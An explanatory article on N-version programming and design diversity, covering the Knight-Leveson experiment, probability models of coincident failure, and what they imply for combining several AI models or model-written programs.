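# Lessons of N-version programming for architectural diversity in AI systems

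## What N-version programming is and why it needs independent failures

N-version programming is a way of building software that keeps working when part of it contains a mistake. Several teams each write a program for the same task without talking to one another. A computer runs all the programs on each input, and software called a voter passes on the answer that most of them give. N is the number of programs, and each program is a version. Engineers have used the method mainly where a wrong output can kill people, as in aircraft and railway signalling. They have argued since the 1980s about how much it helps, and much of the argument concerns whether programs written independently also fail independently. The same question now comes up for AI, because developers can cheaply put one query to several models, or have several models write the same program.

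### From worn-out parts to design mistakes

The idea is older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate human computers, and thought the check would be even stronger if they used different methods.

Engineers first used redundancy in electronic machines to protect against physical breakdown. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) considered computers for space and military use, where nobody could replace a part during operation. Their design splits the computer into modules, installs three identical copies of each, and uses voting circuits to pass on the majority signal. In their worked example, dividing a computer into 60 triplicated modules raised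 its chance of completing its mission from 37% to 95%, assuming the voting circuits never fail. The calculation also assumed that modules fail independently. This is often reasonable for parts that wear out, since one component burning out does not make the other copies burn out at the same time. But the assumption can fail. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

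Software fails because of faults rather than wear. A fault is a mistake in a version, such as a wrong formula in its code, made while specifying, writing or changing the program. It may lie dormant for years, because it causes a failure, or wrong output, only on inputs that trigger it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe this mechanism as deterministic, meaning that a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Three copies of that program will therefore all give the same wrong answer, and the voter will accept it.

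Running identical copies of a program can sometimes protect against its faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely synchronised machines and survived 82% of the failures that the software caused. Many of those failures occurred only in a particular state of the operating system, and the two machines were not in that state at the same time. This does not protect against a wrong formula, which gives the same wrong result on both machines.

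If failures are deterministic, the only uncertainty is which inputs will arrive. A program's probability of failure is the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong, which is very hard to measure by testing when the software is good. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, testers must watch it handle about 46,000 demands without a failure. Each further tenfold gain in reliability requires ten times as many demands. Building several versions of a program looked like a way past that limit.

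Algirdas Avizienis began working on such a method at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, under the name "redundant programming". By 1977 he and Liming Chen were calling it N-version programming. They kept the voter from triplicated hardware and replaced the identical copies with programs written by different people.

### The scheme step by step

The work starts from a common specification, which states what every version must do. Avizienis wanted it to describe the task completely without suggesting a method, because a hint about how to solve the problem pushes all the teams toward one solution. So that a voter can compare the versions, the specification also sets the points in the computation at which to compare them, the form of the outputs, and how far two numbers may differ and still count as equal. This tolerance is needed because two correct programs that do the same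 sums in a different order can disagree in the last decimal place, and a voter that required exact matches would treat that as a failure.

The teams then write their versions separately. Under the rules Avizienis describes, they may not communicate directly. They send questions in writing to a coordinating team, which replies to the team that asked or to all the teams. The aim is to close what he calls "fault leaks", which include casual conversations and a bad manual or faulty compiler that two teams both use. Managers can also require the teams to use different algorithms, programming languages or tools. This is forced diversity, as distinct from trusting that teams working apart will make different choices on their own.

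A supervising program runs the versions in parallel on the same inputs, collects their outputs and applies the decision rule. The usual rule is a majority vote, which selects the output that more than half of the versions produce. At agreed points, the supervisor can also repair an outvoted version by giving it the majority's internal state, so that one error does not disable it for the rest of the run. If the majority shares a wrong state, the repair spreads the error to the version that was correct.

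Teams usually all work from a single specification, so an omission in it affects every team. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an early experiment in which three versions of a reactor shutdown program contained 104 known faults, only 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those were specification faults. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the misunderstandings that teams were likely to share.

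### Masking a failure and detecting one

With three versions and a majority vote, the system still delivers the correct output if one version is wrong. Two versions cannot mask a failure in this way, because a disagreement does not reveal which one is wrong, but they can detect a failure. A comparator compares their outputs and, if they differ, puts the system into a safe state, for example by turning railway signals red.

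A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. The system's response depends on whether those outputs match.

| On a given input | Two versions and a comparator | Three versions and a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One version is wrong | Outputs differ; the system stops safely | Correct output |
| Two or more are wrong, all with different answers | Outputs differ; the system stops safely | No majority, so no output |
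| Two or more are wrong with the same answer | The wrong output passes | The wrong output passes |

A comparator therefore lets through only matching errors, provided that the system has a safe state to enter when the versions disagree. A reactor can shut down, but an aeroplane in flight needs its controls to keep working. How often coincident errors match depends a good deal on the type of output. Two unrelated mistakes will seldom produce the same eight-digit number, but if the output is yes or no, two wrong answers always match, so every coincident failure of a pair gets past the comparator.

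Researchers disagreed about the middle row of the table. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that an N-version system produces a wrong result only if the errors are similar as well as coincident, so a majority of versions failing in different ways should not count as a system failure. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the purpose of masking is to keep the service going, and that a system without a majority provides no service. They added that, by Joseph's standard, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. Their objection is strong for systems that must keep running, but Joseph's distinction is still useful for systems that can stop safely.

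### The arithmetic of three versions

Suppose that each of three versions fails with probability p on an input from ordinary use. Suppose also that the failures are independent in the statistical sense: one version's failure on an input tells nothing about another's. Probabilities then multiply. The chance that two particular versions fail while the third succeeds is p²(1 − p), and there are three ways to choose the two. The chance that all three fail is p³. Since the vote needs at least two correct versions, the system fails with probability

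3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

Lyons and Vanderkulk had derived the same expression for hardware, in which the reliability of one module replaces p and the result is the reliability of the three-module system.

With p = 0.001, the formula gives 0.000002998, or about three failures in a million inputs, where a single version would have a thousand. Five versions would reduce the rate to roughly one in a hundred million. Voting helps only when p is below 0.5. At 0.5 the majority fails as often as a single version, and above 0.5 it fails more often.

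A pair is slightly safer, because both versions fail together with probability p², which is one in a million here and a third of the figure for the trio. Engineers use the term "one-out-of-two system" for a pair that fails only when both versions fail. The drawback of a pair that works through a comparator is that it stops whenever either version fails alone, which happens on about one input in 500.

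These gains come from multiplying small probabilities, and they shrink quickly when the versions do not fail independently. If three versions each fail on one in a thousand inputs, and a tenth of those failures fall on inputs that make every version fail, the vote fails on at least one in 10,000 inputs, more than thirty times as often as the formula predicts. Adding versions that fail on those same inputs cannot lower this minimum rate. If the versions are identical copies, the system fails exactly as often as one program does.

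### Independent development and independent failure

Independent development means that the builders of the versions do not communicate, which a project manager can arrange. Independent failure is a statistical property of the finished programs, and testing for it requires running them on many inputs and counting how often they fail, separately and together. Using "independent" for both has caused a lot of confusion, and Littlewood and colleagues complain in a footnote about how freely writers on the subject use the word. They describe a chain in which different ways of working lead to different programs, which then fail on different inputs. Only the pattern of failures enters the formula, and developers can only hope that the earlier steps produce the pattern they want. Two versions could in principle fail together even less often than independence would predict, if each were especially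 reliable on the inputs where the other is likely to fail.

The founders of N-version programming claimed less than the p² calculation assumes. Their conjecture, as Avizienis quotes it, was that "the independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". One can accept this and still doubt that two versions fail together with probability p². Knight and Leveson objected that no experiment could test the conjecture because it did not quantify the probability. Statistical independence can be tested, and they had tested it in 1984 with 27 versions of one program, publishing their journal paper in 1986. They had reason to doubt independence, because people who solve a hard problem alone often make mistakes in the same places, such as the handling of boundary cases, and separating the people does not make those places easier.

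### AI models in place of programs

AI models can serve in N-version programming as authors of the versions or as the versions themselves. As authors, they write programs that run under a voter, just as human-written versions do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement for large language models (LLMs), varying the model, programming language and prompt instead of using separate human teams. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also varies the agent, the software around a model that lets it work through a programming task. The same test of independence applies. If two programs each fail 10 out of 100 tests, then by Nogueira and colleagues' formula they should share one failure on average by chance alone. A much larger overlap means the failures are correlated.

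When AI models are the versions, either several models answer the same query and a program takes the majority answer, or one model answers and another checks it. Checking resembles the recovery block, an older technique related to N-version programming, in which an acceptance test examines one program's output and a differently written alternate takes over if the output fails. A checking model that would have made the same mistake is likely to miss it, much as a comparator accepts two outputs with the same error.

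The parallel is loose in places. Two models may give the same answer in different words, so a voter for free text needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Asking one model the same question several times is close to running copies of one program, but most models choose their words partly at random, so the answers will not always agree. Faults are also harder to locate in a neural network than in ordinary code, because its mistakes usually come from the combined effect of many numerical weights rather than from a single wrong line. It is therefore more practical to count a model's failures than its faults.

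Developers who want models to fail on different inputs can vary the architecture, the training data or the training method. The architecture is the structure of the network's computation. The training data are the text, code and images it learns from. The training method is the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, such as having it predict the next word and later rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

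Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of words through a stack of layers, each of which combines attention with further processing of every word. For each word, attention estimates how relevant the other available words are and draws information from them in proportion. A state-space model instead reads the sequence in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary, called its state, which it updates at every word. A transformer can therefore look back directly at a phone number that appeared ten pages earlier, while a state-space model can recall the number only if its state has kept it. The two may well make different mistakes on tasks that depend on recalling such details, but either can learn a false claim that is repeated throughout the text on which both were trained.

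## The Knight-Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to test whether programs written separately also fail independently. Earlier experiments could not settle the question. In two of them, researchers assumed independence and accepted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so a mistake common to both could pass unnoticed. Other experiments had found common mistakes, but their designs made it impossible to tell whether these occurred more often than they would by chance. Knight and Leveson needed many versions of one program, a very large number of inputs, and a reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

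### The launch interceptor program

The programming task came from an aerospace company, and other researchers had already used it. The program belongs to an imaginary missile defence system. It receives between 2 and 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to authorise the launch of an interceptor missile.

It first checks 15 conditions. Condition 1 is true if any two consecutive points are further apart than a given length. Condition 2 is true if any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius, and condition 3 is true if any three form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given margin. Condition 4 concerns the area of the triangle that three points form. Conditions 8 to 15 apply similar tests to points that are not next to each other in the list.

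The program then combines the conditions in pairs, using a table supplied as input. A pair marked "and" passes only if both conditions are true, a pair marked "or" passes if at least one is, and a pair marked "not used" always passes. Other inputs select which conditions count, and the program authorises a launch only if every pair involving a selected condition passes. This takes little code, but the geometry has many special cases.

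Each version had to report 241 values: the 15-by-15 table of pair results (225 values), one final result for each of the 15 conditions, and the launch decision. A real system would use only the launch decision. Checking the other 240 values let the researchers detect mistakes that left the decision unchanged.

### Building and testing 27 versions

Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote one version in Pascal. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, fourteen were studying for a bachelor's degree, eight for a master's and four for a doctorate. According to their work logs, the students spent an average of about 48 hours each on the project, more than half of it debugging and testing. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference book, since separate companies would also draw on the same textbooks. Students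 submitted questions by email, under much the same rules as Avizienis describes.

Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification from an earlier Research Triangle Institute experiment to remove ambiguities that had caused trouble there and could have caused shared errors. They also supplied a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures.

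Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Using the same tests for every program would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them, hiding the effect under study. Two hundred tests catch most faults that cause frequent failures but few that cause rare ones. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing all 200.

The accepted versions then ran on one million further random inputs, on fifteen computers, between May and September 1984. The researchers compared all 241 values with those of a reference program, the "gold program", which had already been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. They recorded a failure if any value differed or if the version stopped with an error. They reckoned that a real radar might see an unusual event every ten minutes, so a million such events would represent about twenty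 years of operation.

### What independence predicts

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. The versions failed 18,962 times in total. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight versions failed.

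To work out how many coincident failures chance alone would produce, write pᵢ for the failure rate of version i, which is its number of failures divided by one million. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that only version i fails is pᵢ multiplied by the chance that all the others succeed, which is P₀ / (1 − pᵢ). Adding these terms over all 27 versions gives P₁, the probability of exactly one failure. The probability of a coincident failure is what remains:

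P = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the published failure counts, P₀ is about 0.981165 and P₁ about 0.018708, so P is about 0.000127. If the versions failed independently, there would be about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, but the observed number was ten times as high.

The test statistic, z, measures how far the observed number K lies from the expected number in units of standard deviation. For n inputs,

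z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If the versions failed independently, the expected number of coincident failures would be 126.8, with a standard deviation of about 11.3. The observed number, 1,255, is about 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51, which implies a slightly lower expected number, about 126. A z value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Their formula treats the count as normally distributed, an approximation that can mislead when failures are very rare. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that recalculates the expected number as 127, points this out but adds that it makes no difference with a gap this large.

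The gap widens when more than two versions fail together. The observed counts below are Knight and Leveson's, and the expected counts follow from the individual failure rates.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | about 0.001 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | effectively none |

This makes it less likely that a few more versions would fix the problem. If the versions had failed independently, an input that made four of them fail would have turned up about once in a thousand experiments of this size.

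Knight and Leveson tested whether versions failed together because students at the same university had learned the same habits from the same teachers. They counted the failures that each Virginia version shared with each Irvine version. Version 3, from Virginia, and version 20, from Irvine, failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on all of them. A preliminary analysis of the programs found every common fault at both universities, even though they are on opposite sides of the United States.

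### Same mistake, different failures

The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults in the code. Many were ordinary slips in only one version. One programmer typed the wrong index, so a calculation used the vertical coordinate of the wrong point, and the version failed 1,297 times in a million. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these were generally more obscure.

Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This works in exact mathematics because each angle between 0 and 180 degrees has its own cosine. But near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. Suppose the program must decide whether an angle of 179.98 degrees is smaller than one of 179.99. The angles differ when written to six digits, but their cosines, −0.99999994 and −0.99999998, do not, so the program treats the angles as equal and gets the condition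 wrong.

Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to pick one of the points and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is zero when the chosen point is at an end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer checked only for zero.

These two faults caused different patterns of failure. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. The 180-degree mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. Knight and Leveson attributed the difference in numbers to the surrounding algorithms, which determined when the missing case mattered. The number of shared faults is therefore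 a poor guide to how often versions will fail together.

Each fault can be thought of as a region in the space of possible inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps such regions for some of these programs by varying two coordinates of the radar points and holding everything else fixed. At the resolution of the maps, the program failed at every point inside a region's boundary. The regions differed enormously in size. On coordinates that ran from −40 to 40, one showed up on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, while another needed a spacing of one millionth. Two versions fail together wherever their regions overlap, and the overlap may be large or small whether or not the programmers made the same mistake.

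Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the faults behind the failures in more detail. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked different but still produced correlated failures. Brilliant and her colleagues concluded that certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution, so two programmers may make mistakes at different steps and still produce versions that fail on the same input. Probability models of N-version programming represent this by letting difficulty vary between inputs. Brilliant and her colleagues also doubted that minor changes in the development environment would do much to prevent such faults.

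### How the task itself can link failures

Bishop describes how unrelated mistakes can produce coincident failures even when no input is especially hard to program for. Many launch interceptor conditions are true if at least one group of points passes a test. Suppose a version wrongly decides that one group passes. The mistake changes the result only if every other group fails. Otherwise the condition is true anyway and the mistake is hidden, which Bishop calls error masking.

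Suppose that two versions contain unrelated mistakes of this kind, which occur internally with probabilities a and b, independently of each other and of the other groups. Let q be the probability that the condition should be false, which is when a mistake can show. The versions then visibly fail with probabilities aq and bq, and they fail together with probability abq. If their visible failures were independent, they would fail together with probability only abq². When the condition should be false on one input in twenty, the versions therefore fail together twenty times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent.

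The masking in the launch interceptor is somewhat different from this simple case, but according to Bishop's review it could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten or a hundred. Bishop therefore calls the program possibly "something of a 'worst case'" for error masking. That is a serious reason not to expect the same tenfold excess in other software, but it does not show that versions of other software fail independently. In later experiments with little scope for masking, versions still failed together, partly because their programmers had misunderstood the same things.

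### The dispute over the experiment

Knight and Leveson presented their first results in 1985. Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, then criticised the experiment in a series of papers and talks. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn. Both sides were sharp. Avizienis had written of "classroom programmers" and a "casual programming process", and Knight and Leveson called one of his statements "truly outrageous".

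The programmers were students, and 21 of them had less than a year of programming experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson replied that every university experiment had the same limitation, including those of their critics, whose students had worked in pairs for pay over a summer. They also had a little contrary evidence, since an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a Virginia student who had none. Shape of Code suggests that using students raised the error rate, since later studies with human programmers found much lower rates. That is plausible, but it would not by itself explain the excess of coincident failures. The test calculates the expected number of coincidences from the versions' actual failure rates, so careless programming raises the expected number as well as the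 observed one. Professionals might still make a different mix of mistakes, which this experiment cannot rule out.

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the task too small to allow much diversity. Its specification took six pages and one student had met it in 327 lines of code, while their own flight-control study had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both were tiny by industrial standards, where even a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. They said their specification was short because it left out any hint of how to solve the problem. The longer one prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which limited how different the programs could be. This answers the objection about diversity well, since Avizienis himself wanted specifications to avoid suggesting a method. On size, Knight and Leveson had already conceded in their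 original paper that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, and that results from small programs apply only to the duplication of small pieces.

The critics mainly objected to how the programs were developed. Knight and Leveson had imposed no standard way of working, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous version of N-version programming would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for such software and said they had never claimed otherwise. The students had tested their own programs first, and the 200 tests served only to confirm that a version was fit for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson allowed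 that Kelly's test inputs might have been unusually hard. They said they had followed the method as Avizienis and his colleagues had published it, and that anyone who believed a stricter one would reduce correlated failures needed to show it in a controlled experiment, which nobody had done.

Avizienis and Lyu believed that their flight-control study came close to showing it. The teams removed 82 faults from its six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the study counted faults, whereas a voter compares only outputs, and that it had not tested for independent failures. They also noted that testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of them identical. A group at NASA that included Kelly did run the test, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

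Later evidence partly supports the critics. According to Bishop, a 1993 experiment that used a refined development method and much heavier testing left about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with around 3 in the Knight-Leveson programs. The number of similar faults fell from eight to two. Some of this drop is expected, because the later experiment had 12 versions instead of 27 and so gave programmers fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. The most widespread fault affected two of the 12 versions, about the same proportion as the four of 27 in the Knight-Leveson experiment. Better methods clearly produce fewer faults, but these figures are little evidence that a fault, once made, is less likely to recur in another version.

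The critics also disputed the scoring. Kelly and colleagues thought it extreme to treat all 241 values as a single output when voting, but Knight and Leveson reported that voting on each value separately gave identical results. Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson replied that the specification and procedure were in print. In 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reused both, with AI agents in place of the students.

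A more technical doubt came from outside this dispute, in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), which describes an attempt by Odyssey Research Associates to prove mathematically that another set of student-written launch interceptor routines was correct. A computer can calculate a distance or an angle only approximately. When the true value is very close to a limit, two sound programs that use different formulas may therefore give different answers, one "true" and the other "false". In such cases, the gold program's answer is no more reliable than that of the version it contradicts. Comparing numbers to six digits makes these disagreements rarer but does not eliminate them, because two nearly equal results can still round to different sixth digits.

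This could in principle affect the main result. If the gold program happened to land on the unusual side of a limit, several sound versions would disagree with it at once and the experiment would record a coincident failure. This doubt applies most to mistakes like the cosine fault, which matters only in borderline cases, and not to the 180-degree fault, since three points in a line are in a line however one rounds. ORA also found weak points in the specification. Condition 7, for instance, uses the distance from a point to the line through two others. When those two nearly coincide, a tiny movement of either can turn the line sharply and greatly change the distance. Knight and Leveson had maintained that deficiencies in the specification did not cause the common faults. ORA's examples cast some doubt on that claim, but they do not show how many of the 1,255 coincident failures, if any, arose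 in this way.

### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrow, despite the heated dispute. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for the one program they had studied, and said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They argued that the improvement in reliability from N-version programming may be smaller than calculations based on independence predict, not that there is no improvement.

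Knight and Leveson's practical advice appears in two wordings. In an author's copy of the paper, they suggest that engineers defer using N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives until there is more evidence. When they quote the passage in the 1990 reply, the advice applies only to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment undermined a way of calculating reliability and did not compare N-version programming with other ways of achieving it.

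The distinction matters most for claims of extreme reliability. Knight and Leveson explain that American regulators in practice accepted no more than about one failure per billion hours of operation for critical systems in airliners. The experiment showed that it is unsafe to multiply the failure rates of separate versions, which seems an easy way to arrive at such a figure. The original paper left open the possibility that a larger number of versions could achieve a required reliability, provided that engineers predict that reliability with a model that allows for coincident errors.

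## Why separately built versions fail together: the probability models

A model that allows for coincident errors already existed when Knight and Leveson published their journal paper. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in perfect isolation will on average fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee worked for NASA and had no failure data to fit, so they derived this result from a few assumptions. Knight and Leveson saw a hint of the same effect when they asked their students in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had caused the most difficulty, and found the answers "surprisingly similar".

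### The difficulty function

Two things are random in the model: which input arrives, and which program a team happens to write. Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for one specification, and treated commissioning a version as drawing one of them at random. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on x. (Their own name for it was the intensity of coincident errors.)

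In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a team might write any of four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Only the second and third programs fail on a particular input, so the difficulty of that input is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If better training made those two programs less likely, the same input would become easier. Difficulty therefore depends on the development process as well as on the input.

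Here E[ ] is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each arises in use, so a single version fails with probability E[θ]. If 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and no version fails on the rest, a single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

Now let two teams work without any contact, which in the model means two separate draws from the population. On a given input x, the failure of one program carries no information about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, written Var(θ), is its average squared distance from its own mean, and equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives the central result:

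P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ]² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally hard. Otherwise, pairs of versions fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts. In the example, both versions fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. Independence predicts 0.005² = 0.000025, which is a hundred times smaller. The difference is the variance, 0.002475.

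It may seem odd that two teams with no contact can produce correlated failures. The correlation arises because a failure reveals something about the input. Before anyone sees an output, the second version has a 0.005 chance of failing. Once the first version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second version fails on half of those. In general,

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ],

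which here is 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 in one set of conditions and 0.6 in another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that rare failures are not the same as independent ones. If θ were 0.3 on every input, the versions would be very unreliable but fail independently. Reliable versions can depart further from independence. Since θ cannot exceed 1, E[θ²] cannot exceed E[θ], so the true rate of joint failure is at most 1/E[θ] times the independent prediction. This limit is a factor of two for versions that fail on half of all inputs, and a factor of a million for versions that fail on one in a million. It may partly explain why van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*,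 found that failures among unreliable programs were close to independent. The thesis draws on more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming competition.

### What a majority vote does to hard inputs

With three versions and a vote, the formula for independent failures still holds on each input, with θ(x) in place of p. The system fails on x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, and its overall failure rate is the average of this over inputs. When θ is 0.5, the expression also equals 0.5, so in the running example the vote fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, the same as one version. If the versions failed independently across all inputs, the probability would be about 0.000075. Using five versions, or 101, would not help, because the majority would still be wrong with probability 0.5 on each hard input.

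How much redundancy helps depends on how the difficulty is spread. In each row below, a single version fails with probability 0.005.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Both of a pair fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 on every input | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 0.1 on 5% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 on 0.625% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

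In the last row, the vote is worse than a single version. If most of the population would get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. With a very large number of versions, the system fails on every input where θ is above 0.5 and succeeds on every input where it is below. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which seven versions were best, because adding more did more harm on the hardest inputs than good on the others. So an average failure rate below 0.5, which guarantees that voting helps when failures are independent, is not enough here. Voting is guaranteed to help if θ does not exceed 0.5 on any input that can arise.

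They also worked through a case they considered plausible. On about 99% of inputs, no version fails. On the hardest inputs, one version in ten fails. A single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs overall. Using five versions then reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. The difficulty values were invented, so the example shows how large the error from assuming independence can be, but not how large it is in practice.

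### Two development processes

So far both versions have come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to forced diversity, in which the versions come from deliberately different processes. Each process has its own difficulty function. On a given input x, a version from process A fails with probability θ_A(x) and a version from process B with probability θ_B(x). The draws are still separate, so both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

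P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When A and B are the same process, the covariance becomes the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result.

Suppose process B in the example also has θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs. If these are the same inputs that are hard for A, both versions fail together with probability 0.0025, as two A versions do. If they are entirely different inputs, the versions never fail together, because the covariance is −0.000025 and cancels the independent prediction. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the probability is 0.00125, which is half the rate for two A versions but still fifty times the independent prediction. The pair does better than independence only if fewer than one in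 a hundred of A's hard inputs are also hard for B.

Negative covariance can occur in real programs, but the known cases are special. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation from the Knight-Leveson data and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe the seeded-error experiment as "rather a contrived one". Bishop gives a clearer mechanism, from two programs for protecting a nuclear reactor. A fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could not both cause failures on the same input.

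Even without negative covariance, mixing processes has a guaranteed advantage of a limited kind. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, and expanding the square gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

A mixed pair is thus at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, but it can still be worse than the better of the two. Suppose A has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs, while B has 0.2 on those inputs and 0.8 on another 1%. Versions from B fail mostly on inputs where versions from A never do, so the processes are diverse. But two A versions fail together with probability 0.0001, and the mixed pair with probability 0.0002. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers about this trade-off between diversity and the quality of each version.

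Littlewood and Miller proved that, for systems that work as long as any one version is correct, the best design spreads the versions as evenly as possible among the development processes, if those processes are otherwise equally good. Five versions from three processes should be split AABBC rather than AAABC. They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote among three versions, where mixing processes can make failure more likely even if it makes failure less likely for a pair. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 0.25% of the total. Versions from process A always fail on groups 1 and 2, those from B on groups 2 and 3, and those from C on groups 1 and 3. Each version fails with probability 0.005, and so does a vote among three versions from the same process. With one version from each process, two of the three are wrong on every input in all three groups, so the vote fails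 with probability 0.0075. A pair made of A and B fails together only on group 2, with probability 0.0025, compared with 0.005 for two A versions.

### What a new architecture has to change

For AI models, the development process is the whole recipe that produces a model, of which the architecture is one part. θ_A(x) is the probability that a model trained by recipe A fails on x. The random draw comes from details such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. A recipe that changes only the architecture has its own difficulty function, θ_B. Replacing one of two A models with a B model lowers the rate of joint failure by

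E[θ_A²] − E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A(θ_A − θ_B)].

Because the difference is multiplied by θ_A, inputs that A always handles correctly contribute nothing, however well B does on them. The benefit comes entirely from inputs where A is likely to fail and B is less likely to fail.

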